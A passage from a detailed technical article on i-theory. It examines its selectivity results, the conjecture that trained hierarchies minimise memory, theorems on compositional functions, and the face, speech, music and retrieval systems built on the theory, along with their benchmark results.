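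The idea still holds in two weaker forms. Layers can divide the range of one group of transformations, with early layers handling small shifts and later layers large ones, as the whole and parts theorem describes. A higher layer can also add approximate invariance to a smooth change, such as a turning head, because the argument for such changes doesn't require them to form a group.

### What reaches the top layer

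If two images produce the same output at one layer, no later layer can separate them, so a hierarchy is selective only if every layer keeps enough information. On this point, the theory's forerunners had a stronger result than i-theory itself.

Smale and colleagues studied a network that compares small patches of an input with templates, keeps the best match for each template, normalises the list of matches and repeats this for larger patches. For strings of letters, they increased the patch length by one letter per layer and used every possible string as a template. They proved that two strings then have the same final output only if the strings are identical, are reversals of each other, or are alternating strings of odd length such as "aba" and "bab".

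Three-letter words show how this works. The first comparison ignores order, so the network can't distinguish "ca" from "ac". At the next layer, "cat" is represented by the pairs {c, a} and {a, t}. The pairs share "a", so it must be in the middle, and the word is either "cat" or "tac". For "aba", both pairs are {a, b}, which fits "bab" equally well. The overlap between patches prevents the ambiguity from growing with each layer. But for ten-letter words, the proof uses all 26⁹ (about 5.4 trillion) nine-letter strings as templates in the last layer alone. For realistic networks, the paper proposed measuring the loss of information as the drop in entropy from input to output, but reported no measurements.

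Bouvrie, Rosasco and Poggio, in *On Invariance in Hierarchical Models* (2009), asked which invariances such networks can have. Their networks pool over shifted patches, and any other invariance has to come from the first comparison. Rotation invariance can pass up through the layers because cutting a patch out of a rotated image gives the same result as cutting a different patch out of the original and rotating it. This requires the network to pool over full circles of shifts, so if it includes a shift of 5 pixels to the right, it must include shifts of 5 pixels in every direction.

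Rotations and reflections are provably the only group of transformations of the plane, apart from shifts, to which these networks can be exactly invariant. The networks cannot be invariant to scale, even if the first comparison is, because enlarging a patch moves some of its points outside the patch. I-theory gets around this for a limited range of sizes by storing rescaled templates.

I-theory has no counterpart to the theorem about strings. Anselmi and colleagues only conjectured that the signature at the top of the hierarchy, together with the mean and norm that each layer removes when it normalises its input, uniquely determines the image given to the first layer. The signature discards the object's position, so the means and norms would have to record it, which is possible only if the network keeps them separately for each module. Otherwise, the top layer could at most determine the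 image up to a transformation. That would be selectivity for the whole hierarchy, which the group has not proved.

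## The conjecture that trained hierarchies minimise memory

The group's earlier arguments for depth mostly concern what a hierarchy can compute, such as a signature that tolerates moving parts. In August 2015, Anselmi, Rosasco and colleagues proposed a reason based on storage in *Deep Convolutional Networks are Hierarchical Kernel Machines*. A hierarchy can store a part that many objects share, such as a wheel, once and reuse it, while a single layer has to store the wheel again as part of every whole vehicle. They therefore conjectured that hierarchies of trained HW modules minimise memory while computing a selective and invariant representation.

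The argument for this conjecture treats a layer as a kernel and its units as detectors for inputs near a stored pattern. It treats very narrow detectors as a look-up table, and a stack of layers as a look-up table for parts.

### A layer as a kernel

Each unit in the paper's layers takes the dot product of its input x with a template t, adds a number b, and applies the ReLU (or rectifier), which sets negative values to zero. Pooling then sums the results.

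The dot product of a layer's outputs for two images is a kernel, the kind of similarity function that a kernel machine uses. In the earlier four-pixel example, the template (1, 1, 0, 0) gives the responses 2, 1, 0, 1 to I = (1, 1, 0, 0) and 1, 1, 1, 1 to I′ = (1, 0, 1, 0). With b = 0, the rectified responses add up to 4 for both images. With b = −1, they add up to 1 for I and 0 for I′. The layer therefore represents I by (4, 1) and I′ by (4, 0). The similarity between I and I′ is 4 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 16, compared with 17 between I and any shifted copy of I.

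Any list of features defines a kernel in this way, and the paper calls the step "trivial". It holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so it explains little about what training does. *Convolutional Kernel Networks* (2014) had already given convolutional networks a kernel interpretation.

The paper's stronger claim is that a pooling layer with all templates and all values of b has a kernel that is invariant and, for compact groups, selective. One step in the proof wrongly treats squared distance as a universal kernel, meaning one that can approximate any continuous function. Rectifiers can produce the squared distance between x and t for patterns of unit length, but it isn't a kernel. It gives every pattern a similarity of zero to itself, and a kernel with that property is zero everywhere.

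The conclusion still holds because sums of rectifiers can approximate any continuous function. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) cite this classical result in *Why and When Can Deep*, a review of the group's theorems on depth. The pooled outputs for all values of b therefore determine the distribution of responses, as histograms do, so the earlier selectivity proof applies.

Anselmi and colleagues point out that these theorems do not cover maximum pooling, because a maximum is not a sum over the group. They suggest a soft maximum instead. Apart from a constant in the denominator, it divides the sum of the nth powers of the responses by the sum of their (n − 1)th powers. For the responses 2, 1, 0 and 1, this gives 1.5 for n = 2 and 1.996 for n = 10. Convolutional networks of the time commonly used the plain maximum. This gap in the theorems matters less now, because Cahill and colleagues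 later proved, in their work on max filtering, that maximum pooling over finite groups is selective.

### Units with movable centres

When the input and the template both have unit length, their dot product depends only on the distance between them:

⟨x, t⟩ = 1 − |x − t|²/2

For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have a dot product of 0.6 and a squared distance of 0.8. A rectifier with b = −0.9 then responds only to inputs within about 0.45 of its template, and most strongly to the template itself. Such a unit is called radial, and the template is its centre.

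Without normalisation, the equivalence does not hold. The unit with template (1, 0) and b = −0.9 outputs 0.1 for its own template but 4.1 for the distant input (5, 5), because it responds to every input on one side of a line, however far away. Convolutional networks don't usually rescale every patch to unit length, so most of them don't satisfy this premise.

A classical radial basis function network is a kernel machine with one centre at each training example. Around 1990 Poggio and Federico Girosi generalised it to hyper basis functions, which have fewer centres than examples and adjust the centres' positions during training. Each centre ends up at a weighted average of the examples. An example has a large weight if the network's error on it is large and the response of the centre's unit changes quickly with distance there. If all errors are equal, the procedure resembles k-means, a standard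 clustering method. Hyper basis functions can also learn to weight some input directions more than others when they measure distance.

Moving the centres can save a lot of storage. With a million examples of 400 pixels each, the classical network stores 401 million numbers, counting one coefficient per centre. A network with 50 movable centres stores 20,050. But Anselmi and colleagues note that the examples must far outnumber these adjustable numbers to determine them. Trained deep networks often have more weights than examples, so they often don't meet the condition the argument starts from.

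### Look-up tables and shared parts

As b approaches −1, a radial unit responds only to inputs almost identical to its centre. A layer of such units is a look-up table with one entry per stored pattern. Vector quantization works the same way, compressing data by replacing each input with the index of the nearest pattern on a fixed list.

The comparison with trained networks holds only in this extreme case. Ten look-up units can represent ten inputs, but ten broader units, each on or off, can represent up to 1,024 through their combinations. A look-up table also doesn't help with inputs unlike any it has stored.

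Hierarchical vector quantization stores parts in one table and combinations of parts in another. In the paper's example, two half-length parts, x′ and x″, form four vectors of length N: x′x″, x′x′, x″x″ and x″x′.

- One layer stores all four vectors in full, which takes 4N numbers.
- In two layers, the first stores x′ and x″, which takes 2 × N/2 = N numbers. Each of the four units in the second layer records which part is on the left and which is on the right, which takes 8 numbers in all. The total is N + 8.

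The saving grows with the number of combinations. Ten part types in three positions give 1,000 vectors. If each vector has 300 numbers, one layer stores 300,000 numbers. Two layers store 10 × 100 numbers for the parts and 1,000 × 3 for the combinations, or 4,000 in total. But if M vectors of N numbers each have no halves in common, two layers store all 2M halves, which takes MN numbers, plus 2M numbers for the combinations. That is slightly more than the MN numbers one layer stores.

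| Vectors of length 300 | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 vectors from 2 part types in 2 positions | 1,200 | 308 |
| 1,000 vectors from 10 part types in 3 positions | 300,000 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 vectors with no shared halves | 300,000 | 302,000 |

Two layers need very little repetition to use less memory than one. In the last row, it would be enough for 14 of the 2,000 halves to be exact copies of others. But patches of photographs are hardly ever exact copies. To save storage on photographs, a network has to treat similar patches as identical, and it then can't distinguish images that differ only in those patches. The smallest possible memory therefore depends on how much error is acceptable, which the conjecture doesn't specify.

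The figure of 4,000 also assumes that each second-layer unit stores only three numbers. In an ordinary fully connected layer, each of the 1,000 units has a weight for each of the 30 combinations of part and position, so the total is 31,000. Storing each part only once requires one detector that scans every position, as in a convolutional layer. In a cortex, every neuron has its own synapses, so each position would need its own copy of the detector, and the parts would take 3,000 numbers instead of 1,000.

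A single layer can save storage in other ways. Leibo and colleagues proposed that the brain stores an approximation to a module's templates. In one version, each template is a weighted sum of a few patterns that all the templates share. The 1,000 vectors in the ten-part example are exact sums of 28 such patterns, so this method stores 28 × (1,000 + 300) = 36,400 numbers. That is about an eighth of what the plain single layer needs, but nine times what the hierarchy needs.

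Even the hierarchy with 4,000 numbers stores more than it needs to. Every combination of parts occurs, so the three part types identify a vector just as three digits identify a number between 0 and 999. The list of combinations is therefore unnecessary, and the ten parts with their 1,000 numbers are enough.

### What "minimise" would have to mean

The example shows that a two-layer network can be smaller than a one-layer network. It doesn't show that a hierarchy is the smallest network for a given set of inputs, and the paper has no theorem proving this. The example also leaves out the half of the conjecture about invariance, because its four vectors undergo no transformations.

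A more basic difficulty is that engineers choose the number of weights before training starts, and ordinary training does not change it, whether or not the network finds any shared parts. "Memory" would therefore have to mean something else, such as the number of bits needed to describe the weights accurately enough. The paper doesn't define it or specify which networks the trained one should be compared with, so the conjecture is hard to prove or refute.

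Anselmi and colleagues also explicitly assume that gradient descent, the usual training method, can find the "appropriate" weights given very large sets of labelled data. But training adjusts the weights to reduce errors on the labels, so it favours shared parts only if they reduce those errors or if something in the method steers it towards simpler solutions.

The paper reports no experiment on the conjecture. Poggio and colleagues repeated the four-vector example a year later and called deep networks "very efficient memories", but they didn't measure the storage of a trained network either. One could test the conjecture directly by training networks on data made from a known list of parts, compressing them as far as possible without losing accuracy, and checking whether their size grows with the number of parts or the number of whole vectors.

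### Functions made of small functions

The group did prove theorems about a related question, which is how many units a network needs to approximate a function. Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, proved that deep networks can match the accuracy of shallow ones on compositional functions with exponentially fewer parameters. A shallow network here has one hidden layer. A compositional function is built from simpler functions, for example

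f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈)))

Each of the seven small functions has only two inputs, and together they form a tree. Poggio and colleagues give the number of units needed for accuracy ε when the function has n inputs and its first m derivatives are bounded. Leaving out constant factors, the numbers are:

- Shallow network: ε^(−n/m)
- Deep network with the same tree structure: (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m)

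With eight inputs, m = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 100 million units compared with 700. With 16 inputs, it is 10¹⁶ compared with 1,500.

The proof for deep networks approximates each small function separately. Each of the n − 1 functions has two inputs and needs about ε^(−2/m) units. The proof must also bound the errors as they pass up the tree. Suppose that each approximation is off by at most 0.01 and that changing one input of a small function changes its output by no more than the same amount. After the second level, the error is at most 0.03, with 0.01 from each of the two inputs and 0.01 from the function itself. After the third, it is at most 0.07, which is 0.01 for each of the seven functions.

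Tables illustrate the link to memory. If each of eight inputs can take ten values, a table of the whole function has 10⁸ entries, while seven tables with two inputs each have 7 × 100 = 700 entries in total. Poggio and colleagues connect this to hierarchical quantization. This is the best support for the idea behind the memory conjecture, because it gives exact conditions under which a hierarchy needs far less storage. However, it describes the best network of a given shape and doesn't establish that training finds it.

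The comparison is also less one-sided than it looks from the formulas. The figure for shallow networks is the best possible for the class of all functions with m bounded derivatives, but a particular compositional function may be much easier to approximate. For example, the sum of eight numbers is compositional, and a single linear unit computes it. Proving that shallow networks fail on compositional functions therefore requires specific examples, and the review cites several, including ones by Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir and by Matus Telgarsky.

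The review wrongly gives multiplying d numbers, each 1 or −1, as an example of a task for which deep networks need exponentially fewer units than shallow ones. The product depends only on the sum of the numbers. For eight numbers, the sum can take nine values, and a shallow network with eight rectifiers and a constant can produce the right product for each. The review draws on a theorem by Johan Håstad about circuits of logical AND and OR gates, which can't add up their inputs as rectifiers do.

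These theorems move away from the core of i-theory, because the deep network's advantage comes from locality, meaning that each unit receives only a few inputs. Invariance, in the form of one filter shared by all positions, reduces the number of weights but, in the review's words, "not exponentially". The group also trained two five-layer networks, one with shared filters and one without, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Both clearly outperformed fully connected networks, and the group concluded that most of the advantage comes from locality.

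### Why compositional structure may not be learnable

Since then the group has tried to show that almost every useful function is of this kind. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it is composed of small functions, each with at most a fixed number of inputs, and the number of small functions grows no faster than some power of the number of inputs to the whole function. They prove that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently has this property.

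The proof uses the fact that each step of a computation changes only a few symbols, so the whole computation can be written as a circuit of gates with two or three inputs each. Poggio (2025) replaces each gate with a small subnetwork in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, which lists the language model GPT-5 as a co-author. For inputs of 0 or 1, a single rectifier with output |x + y − 1|₊ acts as an AND gate, because it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. The resulting network's size and depth grow moderately with the required precision.

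If every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, compositional sparsity can't explain why networks learn some of these functions easily and others not at all. Encryption is efficiently computable, but it is designed so that no one can work out the rule from examples. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali about one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If such functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn all small circuits from inputs and outputs. A small network can compute each of these circuits, but training can't be relied on to find it.

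Danhofer and colleagues list two open questions: which compositional functions ordinary training can find, and whether gradient descent can discover the small functions without help. They argue that learning becomes much easier if the examples include the intermediate results. They also discuss rival explanations for why networks cope with many inputs. For example, natural data may lie close to a surface with few dimensions, which could make learning easier even without any hierarchy of parts.

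Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, tested whether trained networks exploit the structure of the target function. They built target functions from small functions, usually with two inputs each, and trained fully connected networks on 512 to 32,768 examples without revealing the structure. For comparison, they trained networks of the same size from which they had removed every connection the target function didn't need. The fully connected networks needed substantially more examples to reach the same accuracy, so they failed to exploit much of the structure.

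The group then gave each unit a position in a three-dimensional space, allowed connections only between nearby units, and let training move the units. On a tree-shaped target with eight inputs, this network closed 51% of the gap between the fully connected network and the one with the ideal connections. When the target was a single function of all its inputs, the fully connected network did better than the one with movable units. The experiment concerns training examples rather than memory, but it counts against the assumption that ordinary training finds shared structure when it exists.

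*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) also supports this view. It reports that compositional structure appears only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. The researchers found this structure by repeatedly removing weights from networks and retraining them.

### Memorisation and excess weights

Large networks have plenty of spare capacity, which a network that minimised memory would not have. In an experiment published in 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 random labels. Standard image networks still learned to give every training image its assigned label. One of these networks had about 1.6 million weights, which take about 51 million bits to store at 32 bits each. That is roughly 300 times the approximately 166,000 bits needed to list 50,000 random labels from ten classes.

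Random labels are like the vectors with no shared parts, since no hierarchy can compress them. Poggio and colleagues had noted that a deep network with more parameters than data can fit the data exactly even if the underlying function isn't compositional. Good performance on the training images is therefore no evidence of efficient storage. The conjecture could still hold, because a network might use shared parts when the labels are meaningful.

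Pruning is more direct evidence against a literal reading of the conjecture. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* notes in its review of earlier work that researchers can often remove a large share of a trained network's individual weights with little loss of accuracy, so the trained network was larger than it needed to be. The conjecture might still hold for the pruned network, but it would then be a claim about training and compression together.

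Having more weights than examples also undermines the group's early argument that networks with fewer units need fewer examples. Poggio and colleagues calculated that for 10,000 inputs and ε = 0.1, a shallow network might need 10^10,000 times as many examples as a deep one. They added that the bounds behind this figure assume fewer parameters than examples, so they don't apply to the networks people use.

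In *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, Huang, Rosasco, Poggio and colleagues (2026) measure a network by the size of its weights instead of their number. They take the square root of the sum of squared weights in each layer, with a correction for the added constants b, and multiply the results for all layers. Their guarantees for compositional functions depend on this norm and on how many inputs each small function has, and they hold for networks of any width.

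The guarantees are weak. For a function of two inputs with one bounded derivative, halving the squared error takes about four times as many examples under the classical theory and 256 times as many under the paper's formula. Huang and colleagues note that their bounds may not be the best possible. They also analyse the network that fits the data best within a limit on the norm, whereas training in practice usually has no such limit. There is evidence that gradient descent tends towards small norms anyway, but how this works in deep networks is largely an open problem.

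Training could still minimise the norm of the weights in a network that has more weights than it needs, but the norm doesn't measure memory. A layer with a single weight of 1 has the same norm as a layer with 100 weights of 0.1, although the second stores 100 numbers.

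## Recognition systems built on the theory and their results

Between 2011 and 2016, Poggio's group and its collaborators built systems from HW modules and tested them on faces, speech, music and photo collections. Several outperformed competing systems published at the time. But a system's score also depends on the features it computes before it uses any templates, and on the classifier at the end. The most informative results are therefore the controls, in which the researchers changed only the pooling or only the templates.

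### HMAX and a layer for turning heads

HMAX pools over positions and sizes, and its higher layers usually use patches of natural images as templates. In 2005 Serre, Wolf and Poggio reported in *Object Recognition with Features Inspired by Visual Cortex* that features of this kind outperformed several leading systems on a variety of image sets. By 2014 one variant of HMAX had scored 74% on Caltech 101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object. Scores like these don't separate the effect of pooling from that of the features and the trained classifier.

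In *Why The Brain Separates Face Recognition From Object Recognition* (2011), Leibo, Mutch and Poggio added a third layer that pools over views of a turning head. They rendered 71 views of each of 10 faces and stored all 710 as templates. Each of 10 pooling units kept the best match among the views of one face. Given a single frontal view of a new face, the system had to rank other views of it above views of other people.

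Ordinary HMAX became much less accurate as the range of views widened, but the version with the third layer did not. The group had similar success in a lighting test with 80 faces, each under 15 lighting conditions. In both tests, using templates from the wrong class gave no better accuracy than ordinary HMAX. All versions used the same lower-layer features, so the gain came from the added templates and the pooling over them. But the pictures were computer-generated, and the group compared the system only with HMAX.

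### Deciding whether two photographs show the same person

Nobody has photographs of a face in every possible pose, light and expression. Liao, Leibo and Poggio, in *Learning invariant representations and applications to face verification* (2013), worked with an incomplete set. They collected about 12,500 photographs of 450 people from the internet, with at least 15 of each person, and treated each person's photographs as a sample from an orbit. Their system works in four steps:

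1. Describe each photograph by local features, such as counts of edge directions in small cells (known as HOG), and compress the result.
2. Take the normalised dot product of a new photograph with every template photograph.
3. Average the results for each person in the template set, which gives a signature of 450 numbers.
4. Compare the signatures of two photographs, and answer "same person" if the angle between them is small enough.

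The main test was Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a benchmark of internet photographs on which random guessing is right half the time. The system scored 87.1%, against 86.2% for the best other unsupervised method. It also beat the best earlier results on two other photo sets, with 81.7% against 78.4% on PubFig and 76.4% against 70.2% on PubFig83.

In the published reviews of *Learning invariant representations and applications to face verification*, one reviewer noted that systems trained on outside photographs had reached 95% on LFW, and suspected that the gain came from the extra photographs and not from the pooling. In reply, the group removed the pooling, and accuracy on LFW fell to 74%.

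The paper has further controls on the group's own photographs. They use a score equal to the probability that the system rates a random matching pair as more similar than a random non-matching pair:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Averages over photographs of one person | 0.817 |
| Local features only, no templates | 0.707 |
| Averages over photographs of different people | 0.681 |
| Averages over random noise templates | 0.649 |

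The gain therefore depends on grouping photographs of the same person, which is good evidence for pooling. But the groups came from name labels on these template photographs, and Liao and colleagues conceded that the system may therefore count as supervised. They argued that a brain could form the same groups by watching faces move.

The system applies no nonlinearity before averaging, so averaging an input's dot products with several templates gives the same result as taking its dot product with the average template. For example, the input (2, 1) has dot products of 2 and 1 with the templates (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average 1.5, and its dot product with the average template (0.5, 0.5) is also 1.5. So the system in effect compares each photograph with 450 average faces, and could have stored only those. Averaging one person's photographs blurs pose and lighting but keeps what the photographs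 have in common. This doesn't require the theory's distributions of responses. On the harder tasks, single statistics such as the average tended to work better than histograms, which surprised the group because a histogram holds more information.

### Faces without detection or alignment

In 2014, face recognition systems first located the face, cropped the photograph and rotated the face upright. Liao, Leibo and colleagues replaced these steps with pooling in *Can a biologically-plausible hierarchy effectively replace face detection, alignment, and recognition pipelines?* (2014). One layer compares about 50,000 face templates with every part of the photograph at 12 sizes. For each template, it keeps the best match over all positions, sizes and small rotations. The next layer pools over photographs of the same person, as in the 2013 system.

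On uncropped LFW photographs, the system scored 84.73% with one type of local feature, 86.15% with two, and 87.55% with two plus a trained classifier. The best earlier system for unaligned faces scored 81.70%, and the best for aligned faces scored 87.47%, but both worked on photographs already cropped to the face. Both earlier systems used no outside data. The benchmark's rules for this category allow training only on pairs marked "same" or "different", but the I-theory system also used people's names.

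The group then shifted the photographs by up to 40 pixels, enlarged them by up to 1.5 times and rotated them by up to 20 degrees. The simplest version of the system scored 84.73% before these changes and 84.62% after them. A standard system with the same type of local feature scored 67.32% on the uncropped originals and 55.28% on the altered photographs. This is the clearest demonstration on real photographs that pooling over shifts, sizes and rotations gives the invariance that the theorems predict.

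The choice of templates mattered more than the theorems suggest. In theory, any template should work for shifts and changes of size, and random noise templates did surprisingly well on faces without a background. They did much worse on ordinary photographs, while face templates still worked despite the background clutter, as i-theory's argument about class-specific templates predicts.

Storing so many templates also made the system slow, and one version took about 45 seconds per photograph. The group reduced this to about half a second, with an accuracy of 82.53%, by compressing the templates and quickly discarding parts of the picture unlikely to contain a face.

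### Templates from videos

I-theory claims that unsupervised learning can use closeness in time instead of identity labels. Liao, Leibo and Poggio (2014) tested this in *Unsupervised learning of clutter-resistant visual representations from natural videos*, using 375 YouTube videos of faces. The lower layers resembled those of the system for uncropped photographs and used 5,500 cropped faces as templates. The top layer stored video frames and pooled over frames that were close together in time.

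This system scored 75.57% on uncropped LFW photographs with one type of feature, 81.32% with three, and 83.23% with a trained classifier. Giving up the names lowered accuracy by about four points compared with the system that used them, although the two differ in other ways too. The group listed the same 81.70% rival, but cautioned that far fewer researchers used the unaligned photographs than the aligned ones, and that their model was probably further behind the state of the art than the comparison suggested.

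Pooling over longer stretches of video gave higher accuracy in a test with windows of 2, 10 and 60 seconds. The group also trained a version on 224 videos of cats and dogs, then gave it 16 labelled pictures to learn to tell lions from tigers. Pooling over 10 seconds of video improved accuracy, but scrambling the order of the frames lowered it to the level without pooling. This is the best evidence that order in time carries the information the theory needs. The learning was not entirely unsupervised, because people had chosen the videos and the cropped templates.

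### Speech and music

Evangelopoulos, Voinea and colleagues (2014), in *Learning An Invariant Speech Representation*, applied a single layer of modules to vowels from TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded speech. The task was to assign each vowel to one of 20 classes. The templates were 14,239 vowels from 118 other speakers, and each module pooled over a group of them with a 20-bin histogram. The researchers formed the groups either by vowel and dialect, using the labels, or by automatic clustering. The percentages are errors of a linear classifier:

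| Base features | No modules | Groups by vowel and dialect | Groups by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mel-frequency spectrum | 48.95% | 45.36% | 47.24% |
| Logarithm of that spectrum | 45.15% | 43.06% | 46.60% |
| Cepstral coefficients | 45.92% | 37.80% | 41.61% |
| Perceptual linear prediction | 45.24% | 38.53% | 41.31% |

The gain depends heavily on the base features. The labelled groups also contain the answers to the task, because each group holds examples of one vowel. Evangelopoulos and colleagues found that the modules helped even when they cut the training set from 45,572 vowels to 46, but they still used thousands of further labels to group the templates, so the result doesn't show that the system needs fewer labels. Clustering without labels reduced the error by about four points on the last two types of feature and increased it on one other. A better classifier, with a separate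 classifier for each of the 190 pairs of vowels, helped as much as the best modules and gave an error of 37.55% on ordinary features.

Zhang, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2014) stacked several kinds of invariance to classify music in *A Deep Representation for Invariance And Music Classification*. They used GTZAN, a set of 1,000 half-minute tracks in ten genres, and took random segments of the training tracks as templates. A linear classifier on the spectrogram, which records the strength of each frequency over time, had an error of 35.5%. Pooling over templates stretched or compressed by up to 40% reduced the error to 22.0%, and adding pooling over neighbouring moments reduced it to 16.5%. Adding pooling over changes of pitch raised it to 18.0%.

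Mallat's scattering transform, with the same kind of classifier, had errors of 21.5% to 24.0%. More elaborate systems had already reached 7.6% to 9.4%, although the researchers had not all split the tracks in the same way. The test set had 200 tracks, 20% of the total, so the rise from 16.5% to 18.0% is only three tracks and may be chance. The drop from 35.5% to 16.5% is 38 tracks and supports pooling over known transformations, and the templates needed no labels. Zhang and colleagues added that covariance, the theory's condition for stacking layers, is usually too strong to hold in practice.

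### Random templates

The system closest to the theorems computes signatures using random patterns as templates and histograms for pooling. Mroueh, Voinea and Poggio (2015) proved in *Learning with Group Invariant Features* that the dot product of two such signatures approximates a kernel based on the average distance between the orbits of the two inputs. A linear classifier on the signatures therefore approximates an invariant kernel machine, without transforming every new input.

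The first test was to detect whether a sequence of five characters, drawn from an alphabet of eight, contained two particular characters in any order. With 25 random templates, each stored in all its orderings, the system outperformed both the raw sequences and counts of each character. The counts are also invariant to order, but a linear classifier can't compute "contains both" from them. The system's pooled histograms provide the nonlinearity that the classifier lacks, so the comparison is evidence that the representation is selective as well as invariant.

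On MNIST handwritten digits, the system used templates shifted by up to 3 pixels and rotated by up to 20 degrees. With 1,000 labelled examples of each digit, it was 98.97% accurate. Convolutional networks had passed 99% in the late 1990s, but with six times as many labelled examples.

The theorem doesn't guarantee this good result. Under the paper's formula, the similarities of all pairs of 784-pixel images fall within a range of about 0.03. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 for 10,000 images, the theorem requires about a million templates times an unspecified constant.

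### Pooling added to a trained network

By 2016 the features that convolutional networks learned from labelled photographs were much better than hand-designed ones. Morère, Veillard and colleagues (2016), in *Group Invariant Deep Representations for Image Instance Retrieval*, used one such network to find other pictures of the same object or scene in a database. They kept the trained filters and pooled the network's output over 49 positions, 10 sizes and 36 rotations. They transformed the picture instead of the templates, which gives invariance for any features but requires running the network on up to 360 versions of each picture.

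The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 when every correct picture comes ahead of every wrong one.

| Pooling | Oxford buildings | Holidays | UKBench | Graphics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.427 | 0.707 | 0.823 | 0.315 |
| Average over positions | 0.477 | 0.800 | 0.924 | 0.322 |
| Average over positions and sizes | 0.537 | 0.811 | 0.931 | 0.430 |
| Average over positions, sizes and rotations | 0.484 | 0.833 | 0.971 | 0.509 |
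| Best mixture of pooling methods | 0.592 | 0.838 | 0.975 | 0.589 |

Pooling over positions also shrank the description of each picture from 25,088 numbers to 512. The best combination averages over sizes, takes the standard deviation over positions, and takes the maximum over rotations. The researchers chose it by its scores on these same four collections, so those scores somewhat overstate its performance.

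The network and its filters were the same throughout, so the gains come from the pooling. They are not evidence for unsupervised templates, because the filters came from labelled training. According to the abstract, each added type of invariance improved the results, but on the Oxford buildings adding rotations lowered the average-pooling score from 0.537 to 0.484. Buildings in photographs are nearly always upright, so ignoring their orientation discards useful information.

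Morère and colleagues also compressed each picture's description to 512 bits and compared it with other descriptions of up to 2,048 bits. Theirs scored 0.787 on Holidays and 0.958 on UKBench, where the best of the others scored 0.738 and 0.875. On the Oxford buildings, theirs scored 0.523, slightly below the 0.533 of a 1,024-bit description.

### How later networks did on the same benchmarks

Supervised networks overtook the template systems on faces almost immediately. In 2014 Facebook's DeepFace, trained on about four million labelled photographs, reached 97.35% on LFW. Google's FaceNet reached 99.63% a year later, and the best networks have since scored about 99.8%, so the benchmark now hardly distinguishes them. These systems used far more labelled photographs than Liao and colleagues did, so the gap doesn't measure the value of pooling alone. In image retrieval, networks trained specifically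 for the task reached about 0.86 on the Oxford buildings by 2017, against 0.592 for the best mixture of pooling methods.

Self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled data, are a closer comparison. In 2020 Google's SimCLR learned features from unlabelled photographs, and a linear classifier on these features scored about 94% on Caltech 101, against 74% for the HMAX variant. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colours, and trains the network to give both copies similar outputs. Like i-theory, it learns from transformed versions of unlabelled images, but it adjusts the network's weights to make the outputs similar, whereas i-theory stores the versions as templates and pools over them.

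## Whether trained deep networks work the way i-theory says

After trained networks had overtaken the template systems, i-theory could still matter to machine learning as an explanation of why trained networks work. Anselmi and colleagues proposed it as one in 2014, describing the theory as a unified account of why HMAX, convolutional networks and other deep networks had done so well at recognition. No single paper sets out the whole explanation, but it amounts to this argument:

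1. A convolutional layer with pooling is an HW module for shifts, and its filters are the templates.
2. Training finds suitable templates.
3. The network's output is therefore invariant to irrelevant transformations and still selective.
4. Invariance reduces the number of examples a learner needs, and this is why such networks do well on pictures they have not seen before.

Morère and colleagues stated the first two steps most plainly. They called convolutional networks "i-theory compliant" and wrote that the architecture provides the robustness, while backpropagation, the standard procedure for adjusting weights, "ensures a proper choice of templates".

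### Evidence for the argument

The first step holds for any network that convolves and then pools. *On the effect of pooling on the geometry of representations* (Bécigneul, 2017) shows the match for a layer that squares its responses, sums them over a square window and takes the square root. Apart from the root and a constant, the layer's outputs are i-theory's signature. The paper also proves that averaging an image over a window of shifts brings shifted images closer together. If an image moves one pixel across and one pixel down, the distance between the two averaged images is at most 38% of the image's length as a vector for a window 10 pixels wide, and at most 10% for a window 40 pixels wide.

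Training could also produce invariance to other transformations. Each layer adds up the outputs of different filters in the layer below. Bécigneul pointed out that if some of those filters are rotated copies of one another and receive equal weights, the sum pools over rotations without being designed to. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues found structures of this kind in InceptionV1, an image network that Google built in 2014. It has families of curve detectors that differ mainly in orientation. It also has separate detectors for dog heads facing left and right, and a later unit that responds to either, much like an HW module with two stored views. Olah and colleagues inspected units one at a time, so they didn't establish how much of the network works this way.

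If a network's performance comes mostly from its architecture, random filters should do nearly as well as trained ones. I-theory gives a reason to expect this, because random templates are enough when the transformations form a group. On the small image sets of the time, random filters often did nearly as well. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) cites a 2009 result by Kevin Jarrett and colleagues on Caltech 101, where one layer of random filters with pooling scored 53% and the same layer with trained filters scored 54.2%. Saxe and colleagues' own random network scored 95.2% on NORB, a set of photographs of toys, where a trained convolutional network had scored 94.4% and the best method in their comparison 97.2%.

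Saxe and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. It compares a filter with a unit-length input at every shift and adds up the squared responses. For any filter whose strongest frequency isn't zero, the total is largest when the input is a plain wave at that frequency, in any position. For example, subtracting the mean from the first section's template (3, 1, 0, 0) gives the filter (2, 0, −1, −1). With inputs scaled to unit length, its total is 10 for the wave (1, 0, −1, 0), wherever the wave starts, but 9 for the filter itself and 4 for the finer stripes (1, −1, 1, −1). A random filter with pooling therefore already responds most strongly to one frequency, and shifting the input doesn't change its response.

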